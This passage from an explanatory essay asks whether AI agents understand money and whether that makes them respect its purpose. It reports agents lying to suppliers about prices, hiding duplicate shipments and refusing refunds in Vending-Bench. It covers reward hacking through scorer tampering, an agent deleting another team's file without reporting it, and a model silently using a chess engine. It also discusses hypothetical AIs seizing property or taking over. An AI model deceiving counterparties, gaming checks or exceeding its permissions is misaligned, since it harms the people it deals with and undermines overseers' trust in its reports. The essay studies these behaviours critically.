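| Gave employees 25 per cent off, when nearly all customers were employees | Who would use the discount | Business judgement |
| Prepared to fix a price for onions months in advance | A 1958 American law bans such contracts | Institutional rules |
| Offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop | The agent couldn't hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage | Institutional rules |
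| Announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive | The vote was about what to call the AI one | Institutional rules |

The invented account looks like a wrong detail rather than a wrong idea, because Claudius correctly required customers to pay into an account but made up the account. Selling the cubes at a loss resembles the mistake about shopkeepers made by the children Jahoda studied. However, those children had not yet worked out why a shop must charge more than it pays, which a language model can explain. Anthropic reports that when an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius called the objection excellent, announced a plan to end discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

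Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, the agent applied the rules of a communal relationship to a market one. It may have failed to recognise what kind of relationship it was in, or it may equally have recognised a sale but cared more about pleasing the customer. The shop's record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

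The onion case is weak evidence, because most people who run an office fridge have never heard of the Onion Futures Act either, but the vote is more informative. A member of staff told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for the name "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it with no evidence that anyone had. When the same person suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected. It misunderstood who had voted and what the vote had the power to decide, which are most of what distinguishes a vote from a show of enthusiasm.

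Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of such a shop, which makes it easier to compare models. In the first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had some runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders, and models rarely recovered. Those were mostly failures to keep track of a long task. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs tells it that only its final bank balance counts. This is close to the goal that Tyler proposed, but the model can only act by running the vending business, so it can't take over a bank.

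By September 2026, the leading model on Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Astra, had an average balance of 15,515 dollars. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports 14,428 dollars for GPT-6 Sol, 10,537 for Grok 4.7 and 9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Grok 4.3 had ended the year with 35 dollars. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about 63,000 dollars, roughly four times the best model's balance.

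The scores are strong evidence that models can predict what money buys. To do well, a model has to find suppliers, bargain with them, notice when one is overcharging and set prices that customers will pay. The gap between the scores and 63,000 dollars mostly reflects business judgement, because dollars are always accepted in the simulation and nothing requires a model to account for why.

A low score can reveal little about understanding, as a result from November 2026 shows. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came twelfth in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item by 新智元 about a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper that describes it, including how demand is calculated. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and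 customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

Fable 5.2 was right about much of this. The suppliers were simulated, and some had instructions to cheat. The balance it was trying to increase was a number in a program, and even the leader's 15,000 dollars could not have bought anything outside the simulation. A model that notices this has recognised that its dollars lack the acceptance that makes real dollars money, which is closer to the third level than anything a high score requires. But Fable 5.2's memory of the paper makes the result hard to interpret, because it may have recognised the test without thinking about money.

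### Rights, duties and roles

Ceresa and Ceresa looked for something like the fourth level inside language models by testing whether a model represents people as holders of roles and responsibilities without being asked to. They gave a model 100 pairs of instructions to pretend to be a certain kind of person in an everyday situation, such as when a child falls over in a park. The instructions in each pair differed only in the word describing the person, such as "communal" or "independent". They compared the model's internal activity across the pairs and extracted the direction along which the two versions differed. Then they gave it 35 new situations with no such instruction and measured where its activity fell along that direction.

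On Ceresa and Ceresa's scale, 1 is the civic end and 0 the alternative, so a score below 0.5 means that the model leans towards the alternative. Llama-2-13b-chat scored −0.047 on role, measured by "communal" against "independent", 0.146 on purpose and 0.219 on responsibility. It scored 0.810 on relationship, measured by "accountable" against "independent". The same method gave 0.707 for honesty. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained models to be honest but have not given them the structure of civic life.

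The comparison between 0.707 and −0.047 is weaker evidence than it looks. Honesty is a virtue and dishonesty a vice, but a person can reasonably be either communal or independent. Somebody who helps a fallen child without waiting for the neighbours is acting independently and may understand roles very well. The situations also deliberately contained no institutional or workplace vocabulary, so they included no judge, bank clerk or landlord whose role the model could represent.

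A newer model, Llama 3, scored 0.905 on honesty, and its purpose score rose to 0.334, but its role score was still only −0.039. The third model, from Mistral, also scored close to zero on role. But all three models are small and old by 2026 standards, and Ceresa and Ceresa say they measured how the models represent things by default, not what the models can do. At most, the results suggest that these models don't start from people's roles when nothing in the situation calls for it. They don't show that a model asked about a mortgage would fail to work out who owes what.

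In *The Participation Game*, Kennedy and Phillips (2023) proposed a test of whether AI can help to make social categories as well as use them. Four to six players, at least one of them known by everyone to be an AI, think of words that fit a category and begin with a given letter. The players vote on doubtful answers, and a unique answer that the group accepts scores two points. If the category were "things people have used as money" and the letter were C, the group would easily accept "cigarettes", but a player who wrote "compliments" would need to persuade the others.

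Such a game would test whether an AI can influence what a group accepts, but Kennedy and Phillips only proposed it and reported no results. Winning it would not amount to taking part in the full sense, because a player who persuades the whole group to count compliments as money can still owe nobody anything afterwards.

An AI system can owe something only if other people treat it as the one who owes. The clearest example of how far an AI has got with this is Andon Market, a real shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of 100,000 dollars, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, interviewed about 20 applicants over video calls with its camera off, and hired staff, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

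Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded that there was no issue.

Andon Labs signed the lease, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, although Luna looks like the employer from the outside. If the wages didn't arrive, the staff would have a claim against the company, and Luna could pay them only with the company's money. Luna performs many of the fourth-level actions, but the rights and duties those actions create belong to someone else. Better models would probably remember the attendance policy, but changing who owes the wages would take a change in the law,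 or at least in what people are willing to accept.

An agent can nevertheless act as though it recognised duties, or even as though it recognised them and preferred to avoid them. The September results from Vending-Bench include many examples of such avoidance. Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested but not received. The second supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so this was not a lapse of memory. Opus 5.5 apparently predicted how a rival's price would affect what the second supplier would accept, which is a fairly sophisticated use of other people's expectations.

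GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most of its customers' refund requests. When suppliers sent it the same shipment twice, it hid the fact, and it recorded hiding duplicate shipments as a policy in its notes. This suggests that Grok had some idea it ought to mention the extra goods, since otherwise it would have had little reason to hide them.

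## Would a system that understands money respect what it depends on?

Grok 4.7 apparently knew that it ought to tell its suppliers about the duplicate shipments, and it hid them anyway. A system that reaches the higher levels of understanding may therefore not behave much better. There are two arguments against this conclusion. The first is that a highly intelligent machine could not confuse a token with what the token stands for. The second is that a machine that wants money must leave people alone, because money is worthless without them.

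### Legg's deep abstractions

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg based his argument about confusion on the view that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions. He cited idealised theories of prediction as support. Solomonoff induction, for example, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives the shortest programs the most weight, so it favours a compact rule over a long list of past cases. He thought the layers of the human neocortex did something similar. He also defined intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, which an agent can't do by memorising what worked in one of them.

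This part of the argument is convincing for money. When India withdrew its 500-rupee notes, a trading program that represented why restaurants accepted them would have lost much less than one that had only stored lunch prices, so competition between traders favours the first kind of program.

One commenter objected that even a superintelligence has limits and has to choose what to think about, and it might not care enough about happiness or smiles to study them. This objection matters less for the acceptance of money, which affects what every trader can buy, than for what a payment means to the people involved, such as whether Maria's 100 dollars were a present or a bribe.

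Even if the AI understands all of this, whether that understanding affects its decisions depends on its goal. Suppose it can either spend a year running bakeries and earn $1 million, enough for 200,000 loaves, or seize the Federal Reserve and print $1 trillion, which shops would then refuse.

| What the AI believes about the printed notes | What it does if its goal is notes | What it does if its goal is the bread they buy |
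|---|---|---|
| Shops will refuse them (true) | Prints notes | Runs bakeries |
| Shops will take them at today's prices (false) | Prints notes | Prints notes |

Correctly predicting what the shops will do changes the AI's decision only if its goal is bread. Legg's argument therefore rules out accidents in which an AI with a roughly suitable goal ruins the currency because it didn't foresee the shops' response. The argument doesn't rule out an AI that ruins the currency knowingly, and Legg didn't claim that it does.

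### Knowing without caring

In his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that a system can understand what people value without caring about it. The title became a standard phrase in the debate. Bensinger was partly answering Richard Loosemore, who thought the usual disaster stories were incoherent. Loosemore argued that a machine that can't tell the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a dopamine drip will misunderstand too much else to ever become powerful.

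Bensinger replied that the machine in these stories acts on the utility function its makers wrote, and is not confused about what they meant. Its world model may represent their meaning in more detail than they could give themselves, but they wrote the function earlier, when neither they nor the machine could put that meaning into code.

Bensinger objects to the obvious repair, telling the AI to make money *in the way its owner means*, because programmers would have to build that instruction into an early version of the AI that can't yet understand it. They must therefore supply some test of whether the AI has understood. Suppose the test is the owner's approval of the quarterly accounts. The early AI learns to produce accounts that the owner approves. A later version knows that the owner wanted a sound business and would be horrified by invented sales, but its goal is still approval of the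 accounts. The programmers can't use the later version's understanding to write the goal, because they have to write the goal first.

In the thread under *Magical Categories*, a reader argued to Bensinger that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to work out what people value. Bensinger answered that the early AI needs only one dangerous skill, programming better AIs. Plenty of people can write good software, but nobody has managed to write down what people value. The more capable AI it builds could presumably work that out, but would have no reason to adopt the answer as its goal.

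The reader also asked why designers would freeze the goal at all, since an AI's moral sense might improve along with its other abilities if it could develop. Another commenter warned that an AI free to rewrite its own goal could wirehead by choosing an easier one. Bensinger added that designers would still have to decide which changes counted as improvements. They can check an AI's arithmetic against known answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a payment has left everyone involved better off.

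*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the intuition some people still have that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was pointless. Its example is an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. A person with that hobby might come to agree that happiness matters more. The AI can understand happiness just as well, but it correctly predicts that pursuing happiness would produce fewer cubes, so there is no mistake in its reasoning to correct.

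This argument seems right, but it shows only that a machine could know what people want and not care. One later critic complained that readers had taken it to show that a machine probably *wouldn't* care. The critic also complained that the argument assumed a hand-written utility function, which language models don't have.

### What language models changed

In Bensinger's story, an AI receives its goal first and comes to understand people later. Developers of language models roughly reverse this order, first training a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then training it to behave as they want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that such models have to learn very early what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness". That doesn't guarantee that either will motivate a model, but the concepts are already there when developers begin to shape its behaviour.

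Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) set off a long dispute about how much this matters. Barnett distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie or keep quiet, from a tool that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. Anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, whether an outcome was good and get a readable answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

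Barnett argued that Yudkowsky's institute had expected such a tool to be hard to build. Soares, who also worked there, had written in 2016 that extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when ordered to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron. He concluded that the institute should now consider alignment easier than it once did, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone's values.

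Barnett's point, applied to dollars, is that Tyler would no longer need to choose between gold, oil and account balances. A program could describe each plan to a language model and ask whether the owner would welcome it. A plan to seize the Federal Reserve would fail this test immediately, and so would the oil bank.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting any particular thing into an AI's preferences. The complexity of human values made this harder, because an unreliable method of installing preferences is more likely to get a long description wrong than a single yes or no. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the institute never doubted an AI's ability to understand people.

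Another participant reduced Barnett's position to a short piece of code that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Bensinger pointed out that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve much of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision and have access to all its information.

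A further comment concerned how complicated the goal is once the system has a good world model. A description of what an owner wants from money may be very long, but if the system already represents it, the goal only has to refer to it, and that reference could be short. But the system will also represent what the owner would say they wanted, and what would make the owner click "approve". References to these are about as short, and training on the owner's approval fits all three goals until the owner is fooled.

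Soares had a similar concern. He told Barnett that the hard part had always been finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than answering everyday moral questions. A language model's verdicts may be right about nearly every plan that people have thought of and wrong about a few they haven't, and a wide enough search will find those few, just as it finds the errors in any other measure. Barnett asked for an example of something people could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that the next generation of models, trained this way, would come up with the idea of having the machines work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability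 in question.

One of Barnett's supporters asked Yudkowsky how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agreed with Yudkowsky's reading of the old argument, was willing to grant that current models do care about people's preferences. He was more concerned with whether they would still care if they also had other goals, met unfamiliar situations or worked on something for a long time with much greater ability. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into ignoring its rules, without relying on filters to catch the results.

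A year later, Barnett restated the claim in terms of behaviour, writing that language models usually do what people mean as well as understand it. His opponents replied that the older theory predicted good behaviour from AIs too weak to get what they want by other means, like Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser, which pleases its programmers until it no longer needs them. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) agrees with Barnett and argues that conveying both words and preferences to a computer went from impossible to possible within ten years.

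Barnett seems to have been right on the narrower question. It has become much easier to tell a machine what somebody means by an ordinary request, and people who think about dollars as a goal should take account of that. His opponents are right that a model's good answers do not show what it would do if it could get away with behaving differently. But the older theory predicts good behaviour from weak systems, which makes it hard to test, since both sides expect much the same from any system that people can safely study.

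### Paperclips at one cent each

According to one argument, a money maximiser would spare people even if it didn't care about them. A forum user called Q Home based a version of this argument on a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Q Home suggested asking instead for paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everybody would destroy that economy, and paperclips would no longer have a price.

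Prices depend on people who trade, just as the baker's token depends on the cobbler. But the argument also assumes that the AI uses "cost" in the same sense as Q Home, and that people would want to live in an economy kept going at the lowest cost. Most of the objections concerned these two assumptions.

One commenter asked how the AI would know what a paperclip costs. If it uses the price of the last sale, it can wait until somebody pays one cent and then end trading, so that the price can never change again. A goal meant to protect the economy would then give the AI a reason to shut it down, because in a working market an extra trillion paperclips would push the price well below one cent.

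Q Home proposed requiring the price to come from an active market. The commenter replied that the AI could write programs to trade with each other. Two programs that pass a single paperclip back and forth once a second make 86,400 sales a day, all at one cent. If the rule counted only human traders, the AI could leave two humans alive. In the commenter's comic version, these two outwit the AI. They build themselves a home in the shape of a huge hollow paperclip and sell it for exactly one cent in front of the AI's sensor. They then buy an ordinary paperclip with an IOU for an unimaginably small sum. That leaves homes as the only paperclips that cost one cent, so the AI has reason to build more of them.

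Q Home thought an AI could learn to recognise one general fault, which is taking complete control of the system that decides its own reward. It would then not need a separate explanation of what is wrong with monopolies, sham trades and keeping two people in a box. A merely unexpected solution may delight people, but other solutions contradict what the request meant. Someone who asked for one-cent paperclips, for example, could not have meant that the AI should set the price itself. Q Home hoped an AI could learn this difference from simple games, before it knew much about human values.

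The proposal does identify a flaw shared by many of the failed definitions of wealth, which is that an AI that prints its own dollars, runs the oil bank or buys from its own company controls the measure of its own wealth. But few cases are as clear as total control. Any large paperclip factory affects the price of paperclips, and the request doesn't specify how much influence is too much. Another commenter gave the example of demolishing a building to put up a better one on the same land, which a rule against breaking things in order to fix them might forbid. Q Home replied that turning a worse thing into a better thing is different from breaking and repairing it for no gain. That is surely correct, but to apply the distinction, an AI has to know which building people would consider better.

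Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that the AI would still need to understand human values, because Q Home wanted it to give things their "proper value", which seemed to mean their value to humans. In terms of utility functions, Demski said, the proposal treats money either as a means to something else or as an end that counts only in the right context. Designers would then be left with the problem they started with, because they would have to make the AI care about the context, which lies outside the AI and which nobody can measure perfectly.

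Demski also thought that Q Home had spent too long on the benefits. He wrote that one might ask somebody who knows a quick way to make 20 dollars why they want the money, but if they know a quick way to make a billion, the only interesting question is how. Q Home admitted to not having a full answer to how an AI would learn to care about such a system, but thought this was an easier question than how to teach an AI human values.

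Bensinger's distinction applies here too. An AI might recognise that it controls its own reward, and agree that this defeats the purpose of the request, but have no goal that makes it stop. Q Home's general fault may be easier to describe than human values, and language models can probably describe it already, but Demski thought something other than the description was missing.

### When trade is no longer needed

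Even a machine that wants what money buys has reason to protect the economy only while it benefits. One of Q Home's readers observed that gold is useless to someone on a desert island, and that a participant who can do every job better than everyone else can leave the market.

The remark about jobs overlooks the gains from trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or 50 loaves, while a person can make 1 chip or 5 loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 chips for each loaf it bakes, whereas the person gives up only a fifth of a chip. If they trade at one chip per loaf, both do better than they would alone. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it doesn't disappear when one side becomes very productive.

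Barnett relies on gains of this kind in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief notes. He expects AIs with goals unlike ours to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, because that will serve them better than overthrowing institutions by force. People could then benefit from trading with AIs even if the AIs did not care about them.

Comparative advantage leaves out the fact that the person owns the land and the oven. Suppose people use some land and energy to make goods for an AI, and this trade is worth 60 a year to it. If the AI took the land and energy for its own machines, it would get 70 a year, at a one-time cost of 50. The extra 10 a year would repay that cost in five years. If better machines later raised the 70 to 160, the extra would be 100 a year and would repay the cost in six months. Trade is profitable in both cases, but theft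 is more profitable once the AI has recovered the cost.

Barnett could reply that 50 is much too low. An AI that seized land would face courts, armies and other AIs with property to protect, and this may well deter it for a long time. But then what the AI would lose by breaking the rules protects people, and its need for their goods accounts for only part of that loss.

An AI whose goal was dollars that people would really accept could not outgrow its dependence on people in this way, because it would always need someone to accept them. But it would not need everyone, and those it needed would not have to be free to refuse. Searle observed that people can accept a status without approving of it. A few thousand prisoners would reliably satisfy the goal if they took the AI's dollars at the canteen because they had no other way to eat.

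### Models that say one thing and do another

Most of this discussion has concerned hypothetical machines. Researchers have also looked for gaps between the knowledge encoded in existing models and those models' preferences or behaviour.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study led by Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to measure preferences directly. Mazeika and his colleagues described two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of people from a terminal illness, and asked which it preferred. They asked in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

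Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability between 0 and 1.

They calculated exchange rates from the utilities. Suppose that saving *N* people has a utility of 2 ln *N* + 1 in country A and 2 ln *N* + 3 in country B. Saving one person in B has a utility of 3, which takes about 2.7 people in A to match. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. GPT-4o would probably have said that all lives are worth the same if asked directly, so it seems to know a norm that it doesn't hold.

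A reader who reran some of the experiments objected that the questions presented each outcome as a piece of news, without specifying that choosing one ruled out the other. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria suggests that the disease may be spreading there, which the same news from Nigeria does not. A model could therefore like the American news less without thinking American lives less valuable. Mazeika confirmed that he had meant to compare the states of the world that the news implied. If so, the exchange rates combine what a model believes with what it values, which need to be separated.

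The results about money are even less reliable. In some of the reader's tests, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, chose 30 dollars over saving a life about 60 per cent of the time, while in others it chose the life about 90 per cent of the time. Mazeika tried the same question and got the life in more than 95 per cent of cases. The reader's estimates also occasionally ranked 600,000 dollars above 800,000, presumably because of noise. Mazeika added that the exchange rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering, and that no model had a single utility function for every situation. The study is therefore poor evidence that models put money before people, or that they care about anything different from what they profess. The models were also answering a questionnaire, with no lives or dollars at stake.

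How models behave during a task is more informative. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests advanced AI, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. Such reward hacking satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure is for. METR found that the models showed awareness that users did not want this, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. Even *Alignment will happen by default*, an optimistic essay that finds less reward hacking than its author expected, grants that the model knows it is doing wrong. The simplest explanation is that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway, though training might have taught them to condemn cheating in conversation without affecting how they represent it during a task.

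Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

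| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself. Differences in understanding are unlikely to explain the whole range of results. Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, yet it made slightly more money in Andon Labs' simulated shop, so it probably doesn't understand tasks and incentives much less well. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the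 task.

The rates do not show what the agents knew. The agent that deleted the file may have realised that another team needed it, or may never have checked. A low rate in these scenarios also does not guarantee honesty elsewhere, since Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about what it was paying for soda. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating in a different test, CheatBench. This was the lowest of any model tested, followed by 39 per cent for the next model, while Grok had 78 per cent.

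Even a low rate of cheating can lead to frequent cheating, because, as Gray Swan notes, agents meet similar opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent met 20 a day and cheated independently on 0.8 per cent of them, it would cheat at least once on about 15 per cent of days. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, it would cheat on more than half of days.

If understanding were enough to make models respect the purpose of a task, they should cheat less as they improve. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic offer some evidence of this. But Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for Yudkowsky's institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when stuck. A model that better understands how a scorer works can use that understanding to serve the scorer's purpose or to get round the scorer.

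Some apparent cheating does turn out to be a misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which a tester tells GPT-6 Astra that the game will measure its chess ability and leaves a powerful chess program within reach. The model used the program in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the help. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a short definition requiring the judgements to come from the model's own thinking. In five further games with this definition, the model did not use the program and lost every time. Five games is a small sample, but in each a clearer account of what the tester wanted was enough to make the model give up an almost certain win.

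## Learning from behaviour whether people want money or what it buys

Hoang could give the chess-playing model a short definition of what he wanted, but few people could do the same for money. Someone who wants more of it may be after security, a bigger house or the pleasure of watching a balance grow, and may not know which. Value learning tries to avoid the need for a definition by having a system infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. This is difficult with money because people pursue it in much the same way whatever they want it for.

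### Coins and meals

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes somebody's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to Ng and Russell.

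People make mistakes, so the learner usually assumes their choices are noisy. Let *Q*(*a*) be the total reward, now and later, that a person expects from action *a*. The usual rule makes the probability of choosing *a* proportional to exp(*βQ*(*a*)), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose the worse option.

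Imagine two people, one of whom loves coins for their own sake, while the other cares only about meals, which cost a coin each. While the shops are open, both work for coins and both buy meals, since a coin-lover who doesn't eat can't earn more coins. Somebody now offers each of them either a coin or a pair of gloves worth 0.5. The coin is worth 1 to the coin-lover. It is also worth 1 to the meal-lover, because it buys a meal worth 1. With *β* = 2, each of them refuses the coin with probability

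exp(2 × 0.5) / (exp(2 × 0.5) + exp(2 × 1)) = 0.27.

An observer could watch a thousand of these choices and be no closer to telling the two people apart.

If the shops shut for good, the coin is still worth 1 to the coin-lover but nothing to the meal-lover. The meal-lover now refuses it with probability 0.73, and the coin-lover with probability 0.27. An observer who started with even odds and sees one refusal should put the chance that this is the meal-lover at 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73 per cent. A second refusal raises it to 88 per cent and a third to 95 per cent.

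This works only if the observer knows what the person expects. Someone who wants money only for the meals it buys, and is 90 per cent sure that the shops will reopen tomorrow, still values the coin at 0.9 (ignoring the wait) and will probably take it.

| Situation | Coin-lover refuses the coin | Meal-lover refuses the coin | Chance it is the meal-lover after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops open | 27% | 27% | 50% |
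| Shops shut for good | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Shops shut, but the meal-lover is 90% sure they will reopen | 27% | 31% | 54% |

If an observer wrongly assumes that nobody expects to spend coins in the shops, it will misread a person who takes a coin hoping to buy a meal. It will conclude, with 73 per cent confidence, that the person values coins for themselves. The same could happen with a currency. If a learner misjudges how strongly the baker expects the cobbler to accept a token, it will also misjudge what the baker wants.

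### What behaviour can settle

Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning remains however much behaviour the learner sees. If people always chose the best option, a reward function that gave every situation the same number would fit anything they did, because every option would be equally good. The noisy-choice rule excludes that explanation, since an indifferent person would choose at random, but it doesn't exclude all the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts reward functions into groups whose members can't be distinguished by a given kind of data, even in unlimited quantities. If an observer only sees offers of coins and gloves while the shops are open, the coin-lover's and the meal-lover's reward functions belong to the same group.

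A change of circumstances can distinguish someone who wants money from someone who wants what it buys. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same amount in every situation. The two people's rewards differ by more than that, so they must act differently in some task, as they do when the shops are shut. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an experimenter who can choose which environments to put a person in, with or without restrictions.

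An experimenter can easily make laboratory coins worthless to see whether people still want them, but doing the same with dollars would mean persuading a country's shops to refuse them. Governments occasionally withdraw banknotes from use, but people's behaviour afterwards is hard to interpret. Somebody in India who still had many withdrawn 500-rupee notes in November 2016 may have valued the notes themselves, or may have been waiting for the bank queue to shorten before the December deadline for depositing them.

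*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) offers a way to learn more while the shops stay open, by comparing behaviour at different levels of patience. Suppose a coin buys a meal only tomorrow. A patient meal-lover values the coin at 0.9 and refuses it 31 per cent of the time, while an impatient one values it at 0.5 and refuses it half the time. A coin-lover enjoys the coin at once, so patience makes no difference to how often they refuse it. But the learner has to know how patient people are, and it has to observe the same wants at two levels of patience, whereas two different people may differ in both wants and patience.

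The researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that a learner can't recover people's wants from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations, because some very simple explanations are exactly wrong. Abram Demski describes this result in a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, also titled *The Pointers Problem*. The noisy-choice rule, for example, depends only on the product *βQ*, so changing the sign of both *β* and *Q* leaves every prediction the same. A person who keeps taking coins may like coins and choose well, or hate coins and choose badly. People dismiss the second explanation because they already have assumptions about each other. Armstrong proposes asking people for more input so that the learner has those assumptions too.

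Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several reward functions may fit the observed behaviour, and plan for whichever would give the worst result. Their algorithm does this for choices between two policies, or ways of behaving. Suppose an assistant manages two coins and can't tell whether its owner values coins themselves or the meals they buy. Spending both coins is worth 2 to an owner who values meals and 0 to one who values coins, and saving both is the reverse. Spending one and saving one is worth 1 to either owner, so the worst case is 1 rather than 0.

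Such caution seems sensible when the assistant is handling someone else's money. But if the remaining candidate owners include Armstrong's reversed owner, who hates everything the ordinary owner likes, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and the assistant can do no better than leave both at zero. Caution is therefore useful only after someone has ruled out the absurd candidates, which can't be done from the owner's behaviour alone.

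### Choosing between two clips

Developers often ask people to compare options instead of waiting to see what they do. A preference model is a model trained on such choices to predict which option people would prefer. In a common version, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour. The model adds up the rewards in each clip to get *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*), and predicts that people choose *A* with probability

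1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)))).

This is the noisy-choice rule with two options and *β* = 1. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices.

The formula counts only what happens during the clips. Marklund and Van Roy point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also consider what will probably happen next. A chess player may prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, though the player's only goal is to win. A model that ignores the rest of the game can fit this choice only by assigning reward to the capture itself. Similarly, if somebody prefers the clip that ends with a coin in hand, the model assigns reward to having the coin.

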